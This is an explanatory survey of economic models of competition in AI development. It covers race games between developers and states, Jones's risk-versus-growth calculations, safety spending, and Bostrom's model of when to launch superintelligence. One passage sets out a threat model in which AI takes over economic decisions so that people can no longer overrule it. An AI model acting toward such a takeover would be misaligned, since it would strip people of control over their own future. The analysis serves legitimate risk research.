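# Competition in AI development and the choice between speed and safety

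## The question: speed, safety and competition in AI development

Several companies, and to a disputed extent several states, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Any of them can move faster by doing less work on safety. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have asked whether competition rewards that choice, and how much danger the expected gains from advanced AI could justify. They are mostly concerned with human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, either of which would end the benefits for everyone involved, including the winner.

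The heads of the leading companies acknowledge this danger but continue to build AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says that Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability at 10 percent or more. The essay, written by a philosophy teacher, also reports that students who have fully grasped the argument for the risk tend to ask why anyone is still building.

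Such conduct could make sense for two reasons. A developer might judge that new medicines and faster economic growth are worth the gamble, and would take it even without rivals. Or it might prefer to go slower but expect a rival to finish first if it did. The difference matters for policy. A developer that hurries only because of its rivals would welcome a common rule (one speed limit that binds every developer), but one that thinks the gamble is worthwhile would oppose it.

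### Who competes, and for what

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes both AI developers and "state-like actors" in its definition of competitive dynamics. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks.

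The evidence for an AI race between states is weaker than public statements about it suggest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect American statements that treat the race as a fact, including a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They also find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to win one, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip exports. They worry that talk of a race could push China into one.

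The prize is what a developer gains by finishing first rather than later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual sources of a company's first-mover advantage: patents and secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They also note that late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which some business scholars think often outweighs the advantage of being first. The race may also have no end, in which case developers would keep competing to stay ahead, and the pressure to hurry would last as long as the field stayed close.

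For a state, the prize could be far larger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the idea that AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. The paper doubts that finishing first would be enough. A lead of fifteen steps may give a state this power even if a lead of one step does not, but a rival that sees the gap opening can steal the leading system or sabotage the data centres that run it. The size of the prize is therefore uncertain for both companies and states, though most models of racing take it as given.

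### What safety work costs

Compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them, is the main input of a frontier AI company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides it among three uses, which are serving customers, research that makes systems more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. Gan assumes, for illustration, that a company at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. Because all three uses draw on the same chips, raising the safety share to 10 percent would mean taking compute from capability research or from serving customers.

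Safety work also takes staff and time that could go toward faster development. Askell and colleagues include preparing data, testing systems and studying their likely effects on society, as well as being willing to delay a release or drop a project that fails its tests. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early formal model, reduces these demands to two numbers, a cost and a speed. A safe developer pays the cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances at some speed greater than 1.

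Speed also limits safety work indirectly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case where racing (developing at the highest speed available) makes progress twice as fast. Each generation of systems then stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it, or to use it in their research, before a more dangerous one replaces it. They also give the counterargument that safety researchers need capable systems to study and to help them, so slowing capability down slows part of their work too. This applies less to laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the AI is.

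Companies have selfish reasons to be careful, since unsafe products drive away customers, damage their reputation and lead to lawsuits. In many industries, these incentives do much to keep products safe. Askell and colleagues think they are weaker in AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Regulation could make up for the weaker incentives. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of early 2026, most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, although twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025.

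### Three meanings of "rational"

People who call racing rational may be answering any of three questions.

They may mean that racing is best for one developer, given what its rivals do. A set of choices is an equilibrium when no participant would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers each earn 5 when both race, and either would earn 3 by slowing down alone. Both racing is then an equilibrium, even if each would earn 6 by slowing down together.

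They may mean what is best for all developers as a group. This can differ from what is best for one developer because of externalities, which are costs that fall on others and that a developer therefore leaves out of its own calculation. Suppose three developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and one of them speeds up, raising the probability of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. The expected loss across the three rises by 9. The developer that sped up bears 3 of that and has no selfish reason to count the other 6.

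The question may also be about what is best for everyone affected. Gan distinguishes this from what is best for the developers. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the companies' joint payoff, leaving out customers' gains and the losses that people outside the companies could suffer. Including those people does not automatically favour caution. Each month of delay hurts a patient with a fatal disease that advanced AI might cure, while a healthy person with decades ahead has more to lose from a catastrophe.

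An argument about one of these questions does not settle another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. The moral claim would also require the nation's victory to be much better for the world. Dangerous conduct also does not prove that a developer has misjudged the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes the point that competition can change the value of taking a risk even for someone who sees the risk clearly.

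The discussion so far treats a company or a country as a single actor with one goal. Askell and colleagues often assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but they use it as a worst case because most other motives of the people who run and staff a company would make it more careful.

### Putting numbers on danger and delay

A hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of the event over a year. The chance is less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the event did not happen in an earlier month. In Gan's notation, H is the total hazard over the period, here 0.12, and the probability of the event is 1 − e^(−H).

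The catastrophe probability is the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period considered. At the same 1 percent a month, an 18-month period of development has a catastrophe probability of about 16 percent, and a 36-month period about 30 percent. If the hazard stays constant, going slower is worse because it prolongs the exposure. Going slower helps if the added months let safety work reduce the hazard. At 0.4 percent a month, the probability over 36 months is about 13 percent. This is the hope behind pacing, which means holding development below full speed so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Amodei called for pacing in September 2026.

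Delay itself makes a benefit worth less to a developer, at a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 3 percent, a benefit of 100 counts as about 97 today if it arrives in a year, and about 74 if it arrives in ten. The higher the rate, the more a developer minds waiting for the prize. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms, a lower discount rate therefore makes pacing easier to sustain.

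### Two games

Game theorists describe the choice between racing and pacing with small tables of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues' model produces two well-known games from one set of rules. Two countries each choose to race or pace without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one will develop AGI first. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it is more likely to be first. If either races, both incur a shared penalty, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

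Let finishing first be worth 10 and finishing second 2, and let a country that paces against a racing rival keep a one-in-four chance of winning. With a shared cost of 1, the expected payoffs are these (country A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately and each do better by betraying the other. If B paces, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both paced.

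Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else as it was:

| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.) If B paces, A now does better by pacing too, getting 6 instead of 5. A does better by racing only if B races, getting 3 instead of 1. The game has two equilibria, one where both countries pace and one where both race, and each country prefers the first.

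In this example, a country expects to gain 2 by racing against a rival that paces, because racing raises its chance of winning from one half to three quarters and winning is worth 8 more than losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below this gain and a stag hunt if it is above.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A would break an agreement to pace even if it were certain that B would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties that change the payoffs. In the stag hunt, A needs only enough confidence that B will pace. With the payoffs in the table, pacing is A's better choice if it thinks the probability of B pacing is above two thirds. Below that, A will race even though the outcome it most wants is for both to pace.

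The stag hunt has a second, worse equilibrium because of the assumption that the shared loss is the same whether one country races or both do. Once B is racing, A adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer increased the shared loss by more than 2, A would do better to pace even when B races. The numbers matter only for comparisons like this one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use similar tables with different payoffs, likewise say that only the order of their outcomes matters. Which of the two games is closer to AI development is still disputed.

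### One decision-maker, then several

Neither table can show whether a developer would have chosen to hurry without rivals. To test that, suppose there is only one developer. It values only the prize, discounts it at 3 percent a year, and has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if it launches now. Waiting a year reduces the prize's present value by about 3 percent, so the developer will wait if the extra safety work raises its chance of avoiding catastrophe above about 82.4 percent.

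Suppose the developer now has a rival, waiting a year cuts its chance of finishing first from 50 to 40 percent, and second place is worth nothing. To make up for that, its chance of avoiding catastrophe would have to rise to 103 percent, so no amount of safety work could justify waiting. The numbers are invented, and the example treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the prize, which few people would accept. But it separates the two explanations for why worried people keep building. The first step is to estimate how much risk a single decision-maker would accept for the sake of growth and longer lives, because only the risk developers accept beyond that can be attributed to rivalry. Experiments and the historical record can then test whether real people and companies behave as the models predict.

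## Economic growth and longer lives as reasons to accept risk

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024; working paper 2023), the economist Charles Jones worked out how much danger a planner should accept for the sake of AI's benefits. The planner is a hypothetical decision-maker who chooses for a whole society and has no rivals. The planner can run an advanced AI that makes the economy grow much faster than usual, but each year of running it carries the same small chance of killing everyone. The only choice is how many years to run it.

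### The stopping rule

Suppose the AI runs for T years. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at rate g, so it reaches c = c₀e^(gT). The yearly hazard of extinction is h, so humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. Humanity then either dies out or enjoys the higher consumption forever, with no further growth. The planner chooses T to maximise e^(−hT) × u(c), where u(c) is utility, a number for how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, with death counted as zero.

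Running the AI a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is a chance h of losing everything, which comes to h × u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner keeps going while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when they are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / h

The left side, which Jones writes as v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the utility of a year of life into money, and dividing by c converts that money into years of consumption. The planner therefore stops when a year of life becomes worth g/h years of consumption.

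American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. This figure comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Jones's calculation uses annual consumption of about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption at today's level.

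Suppose growth is 10 percent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and the hazard is 1 percent. Then g/h is 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. If today's consumption is set to 1, the value of a year of life at consumption c is 6 + ln(c). This value reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold (ln(c) = 4). At 10 percent annual growth, that takes 40 years, and the probability of catastrophe over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent.

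Economists measure the curvature of utility with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 when utility is logarithmic. When the coefficient is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This value reaches 10 once consumption has risen by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years.

| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Catastrophe probability |
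|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio g/h falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up". The table shows that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

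People with different incomes would also choose differently. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would run the AI for about 11 years at the 1 percent hazard, accepting about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones made the related point that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. A developer with logarithmic preferences who believed in the 10 percent growth and the 1 percent hazard would accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe even without a competitor.

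### Why even unlimited growth justifies little risk

At a risk aversion of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Doubling everyone's consumption raises utility to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9. A planner who gambles on unlimited wealth therefore risks losing 6 units of utility to gain at most 1. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, the gamble is worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe is below one in seven, about 14 percent.

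Living standards would probably rise even without AI, so Jones's second model assumes that consumption grows at 2 percent a year without it. People die at a rate of 1 percent a year, and the planner discounts later years by a further 1 percent. Adopting AI brings faster growth but also a single, immediate chance of extinction. The planner adopts AI only if that chance is no higher than a cutoff. If AI made consumption unlimited at once, the cutoff would be 7.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2 and 2.6 percent at 3. It would be only slightly lower for 10 percent growth, because that growth soon takes people close to the model's ceiling on utility.

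Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a planner with those preferences would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer risk aversion above 1.

Houlden, in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an objection to the ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. If new products keep raising the best life that money can buy, the ceiling rises too, and growth that brings new products is worth more than the formula implies.

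Houlden also adds ordinary growth to Jones's first model. The economy grows at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and the danger builds up over time instead of arriving at once. In the case closest to logarithmic utility, the planner turns the AI off after 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the catastrophe probability from about 31 to 14 percent. The planner stops earlier because AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and because a catastrophe destroys a future that would have kept improving. At a risk aversion of 2, with the same 10 percent growth and 1 percent hazard, the planner would not turn the AI on unless the discount rate was above 7 percent.

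Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model of growth. In their April 2026 revision, a planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might refuse to develop the most powerful AI if the risk could not fall to zero. The planner would reverse that refusal only if utility were unbounded. Their welfare formula includes consumption and humanity's survival but not the reduction in ordinary deaths that changes Jones's answer.

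### Lives against lives

AI capable of such growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones represents this by letting AI cut the death rate in half, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs rise steeply:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited growth, deaths halved |
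|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones summed this up for SIEPR as a rise in acceptable risk from 4 percent to "25 percent or even more".

Most of the rise comes from longer lives, not greater wealth. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year for time and another 1 percent for the chance of death, so an endless stream of years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A planner who takes a 25 percent risk of losing those 67 years still expects 50, the same as before. Under the same formula, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 would accept a risk of about 26 percent for the halved death rate alone, with growth still at 2 percent.

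Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumer goods do. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) treats death from cancer and death from AI as equivalent, so only the total risk matters. If AI prevents more deaths than it is expected to cause, the planner is better off.

That reasoning treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Any one person faces the same risk of death in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and future generations are one reason to think so. Treating extinction as worse would lower the cutoffs.

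In the model, AI also makes the population grow faster, because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, and the planner counts everyone alive at each date. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tested how much this affects the risk the planner accepts, which is about 30 percent in the original model. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts a 52 percent risk when welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, and 36 percent when it rises with the logarithm of that number. The accepted risk drops to 8 percent if the value of each additional person falls faster still.

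### How large the gains could be, and how soon

Under the stopping rule, switching the AI on is justified only if it makes the economy grow fast enough. At a hazard of 1 percent and a value of life of 6, growth below 6 percent a year is too slow at all three levels of risk aversion. Jones chose a growth rate of 10 percent to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

Estimates fall on both sides of that line. Growiec and Prettner cite work by Daron Acemoglu and others, who expect a small to moderate rise in growth if AI takes over only some tasks. If machines could do every economically valuable task, including research, better than people, Growiec and Prettner expect growth to approach the historical growth rate of computing power, 20 to 30 percent a year. Labor limits growth today because the number of workers can't increase quickly. Once machines can replace workers, output can grow as fast as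 the stock of machines.

Energy supplies, electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow this down. Growiec and Prettner mention these obstacles but assume that investment will overcome them. They also note that companies have to reorganise their work before a new technology raises productivity, which can stagnate or fall in the meantime. The forecasts they collect for when AI this capable will arrive range from 2027 to 2047.

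The fastest growth may come only with the greatest danger. Growiec and Prettner argue that human managers and officials would hold the economy back long after machines could do everything else, so explosive growth requires an AI takeover, in which AI makes the main decisions and people can no longer overrule it. They describe four uncertain steps: whether such AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals conflict with human welfare, and whether it can correct its goals if they later prove wrong. With even odds at each step, the probability of catastrophe is about 19 percent and the probability of a safe growth explosion is about 6 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, either the AI never arrives or people stay in charge and growth rises less. These odds are only illustrative, but they show why a planner cannot combine 30 percent growth from an optimistic forecast with a 1 percent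 hazard from a different one. If growth and hazard both triple, final consumption and the probability of catastrophe under Jones's rule stay the same, but are reached in a third of the time.

The evidence for the medical gain is thinner. Jones points to AI's use in predicting protein structures, discovering drugs and reading medical images, but none of these uses shows how many deaths AI will prevent, and the halved death rate is an assumption. A promising molecule still has to go through clinical trials, and researchers have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment lengthens lives. AI could choose better candidates and design better trials but might not shorten that wait much.

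The size of the medical gain matters more in Jones's formula than its speed. At a risk aversion of 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff is 29 percent if deaths halve at once and about 23 percent if they halve only after twenty years. If AI reduces deaths by a tenth instead of a half, the cutoff is about 10 percent. The cutoff also depends on how much deaths would have fallen without AI. If ordinary medicine was going to reduce them by a quarter anyway, the cutoff for AI that halves them at once is about 18 percent.

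Delay seems to do little harm in this model because everyone in it can expect to live another hundred years. Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch AI starts instead from the number of years that people alive today have left.

### Paying for safety

Jones takes AI development as given and asks a different question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones gives the comparison little weight because there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

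If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per head of about $85,000. Jones estimates that if the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

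To account for the effectiveness of spending, he assumes a 1 percent risk, of which money can remove at most half, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In his model, the best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very small or the spending did little.

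These recommendations look too high given the model's assumptions. In the main case, spending a year of GDP costs $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective, return well under a dollar each. Yet the recommended spending is more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures spending over ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. The abstract of the published chapter still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases considered.

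A simpler test that avoids the problem is to compare the cost per person with the value of the reduced risk of death. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. The ordinary value of a life can therefore justify large safety budgets if safety research works considerably better than Jones's main case assumes.

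The same value of life can justify both accepting a large risk and spending heavily on safety. It makes the planner reluctant to risk lives for more consumption and willing to give up consumption to protect them, but also willing to accept one risk of death to escape a bigger one. A 29 percent cutoff is the highest risk the planner would accept if the only alternative were to go without AI. The planner would much prefer the same AI at a 5 percent risk, and would pay to reduce the risk further. A company that paid for that reduction would receive little of the benefit, because most of the $100,000 per person would go to people who are neither its owners nor its customers.

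### Pausing, and a hazard that changes

The planner in Jones's model cannot wait for a safer AI. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen, and Houlden adds this option. A six-month pause lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and the AI then produces 30 percent growth. In most cases the pause reduces welfare because it postpones the growth. It raises welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. A planner with low risk aversion runs the AI for longest, so a lower hazard reduces that planner's total risk the most. The largest welfare gain is 3.27 percent, while the losses are around 0.4 percent.

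Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause reduces the hazard from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a thirteen-year pause reduces it to 0.27 percent. In the original post, Houlden reported that pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner had either low risk aversion or a low discount rate. In August 2025 Houlden found an error that had made the code miss some of the best choices. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. All these results assume that researchers use the pause for safety work, without which Houlden says it would not reduce the risk.

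The hazard may also continue after launch. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that serves people well at first but becomes dangerous later, because its side effects build up or its goals no longer suit new circumstances. A lasting hazard could offset the medical gains. If AI cut the ordinary death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year but added a permanent 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction, each person's chance of dying in a given year would still be about 1 percent. People would live no longer on average, so only economic growth could justify the risk.

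In newer models, the hazard depends on what developers do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses Gan's model of AI development, in which safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage of capability less dangerous. Delay therefore reduces the risk only if this effect outweighs the longer exposure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies a limit on the monthly hazard, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. At one assumed level of safety-research productivity, the limit reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, and customers receive 13 percent less in AI services over five years. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner would reject either risk for 10 percent growth alone. If the death rate were also halved, the planner would accept the 8 percent risk but not the 75 percent risk.

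## How long to wait: early launch compared with more safety work

The average person alive today has about 40 years left to live, and waiting for safer AI uses up some of that time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will do so before long. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk a heart attack in the meantime. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse superintelligence still die of disease and old age, whereas refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe.

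### Now or never

In Bostrom's first model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. (Global life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

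If the launch has a probability x of immediately killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without superintelligence as long as x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence would raise remaining life only to 60 years, the break-even risk is 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is easy to misread as an acceptable level of risk. In the model, a launch with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone that day still raises expected life from 40 years to 56. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that the model shows such a risk to be acceptable, saying it shows only that expected lifespan rises under the stated assumptions. He also said that he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer people who claim or imply that even a much smaller risk from AI must shorten lives.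 Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The break-even risk falls by more than half if later years count for less. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about as much as 18. The break-even risk is then 44 percent, and a life that never ended would raise it only to 45 percent.

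The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Some forum commenters objected that people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the break-even risk without discounting would be 49 percent.

### When to stop waiting

A planner who can choose the launch date must compare the danger of launching now with the deaths that occur during a delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. The equivalent continuous rate, k, is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 per year.

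If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year of safety work lowers it by about 2.1 percentage points. With 1,400 years of life at stake, that reduction adds 29.5 expected years, and the year of waiting adds one more, for a total gain of 30.5. But each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, and so of losing an 80 percent chance of 1,400 more years. The expected loss is 28 years, so waiting is slightly better. At a risk of 18 percent, the gain is about 27.5 years and the loss 28.7, so launching is better.

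In general, waiting is worthwhile as long as

kp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p)

where p is the current catastrophe probability. The two sides are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

With the numbers above, this threshold is 18.6 percent. A planner who starts at a risk of 20 percent waits 8.1 months to reach it, and one who starts at 50 percent waits 9.4 years.

The threshold does not depend on the starting risk or on how long the planner has already waited. A planner who starts at 50 percent and repeats the calculation five years later will find that the risk has fallen to 29.5 percent and that 4.4 years of waiting remain, so the planned date stays the same. Bostrom suggests that real decision-makers might keep postponing the launch anyway, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to prefer a later date.

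The best wait depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk:

| Risk removed per year | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
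| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The waiting times come from Bostrom's table, except for the 31.4 years, which the table misprints as 14.3. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula also gives 31.4.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, a year's delay lowers a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die waiting, so the planner launches at once with the full 50 percent risk. When safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, the planner waits less than two years and launches at a risk of 1 percent. The planner waits longest when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still fast enough to justify the delay.

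### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three considerations. The first is a discount rate of 3 percent. He also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that people are risk-averse about how long they will live. With safety work removing 10 percent of the risk each year, the results change as follows:

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
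|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch is much better, however, discounting shortens the wait, because each year of delay is a year without the improvement. With a starting risk of 50 percent and life twice as good after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. If life is no better, the same change lengthens it from 10.4 years to 12.5.

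Assuming an even better life after the launch has a limited effect on the wait. If that life were ten times as good as now, a planner who starts at 50 percent and discounts at 3 percent would wait 4.1 years. If it were infinitely good, the planner would still wait 3.6 years, because the delay improves the chance of reaching it.

Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, taken from health economists' studies of how people value longer lives. Someone with this coefficient would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, because they would need a chance of winning above 60 percent. Bostrom, too, thinks few people would take the coin toss. The coefficient is much lower than the 2 in Jones's calculations, but Jones's figure describes how people value extra consumption, not extra years. The health economists' studies can only cover lifespans that people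 can imagine, so applying the result to a life of many centuries is a large extrapolation.

The choice of assumptions matters most when safety work is slow. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best waits under the four sets of assumptions are zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years. If it removes 50 percent a year, all four are between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The model is therefore of little use in deciding when to launch for a planner who doubts that safety work will make much progress.

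### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety work will probably speed up once researchers can study AGI itself and use it in their research. In his multiphase model, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before AGI arrives. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months and 25 percent for the following year. Once researchers have solved the easier problems, the rate drops to 5 or 10 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on.

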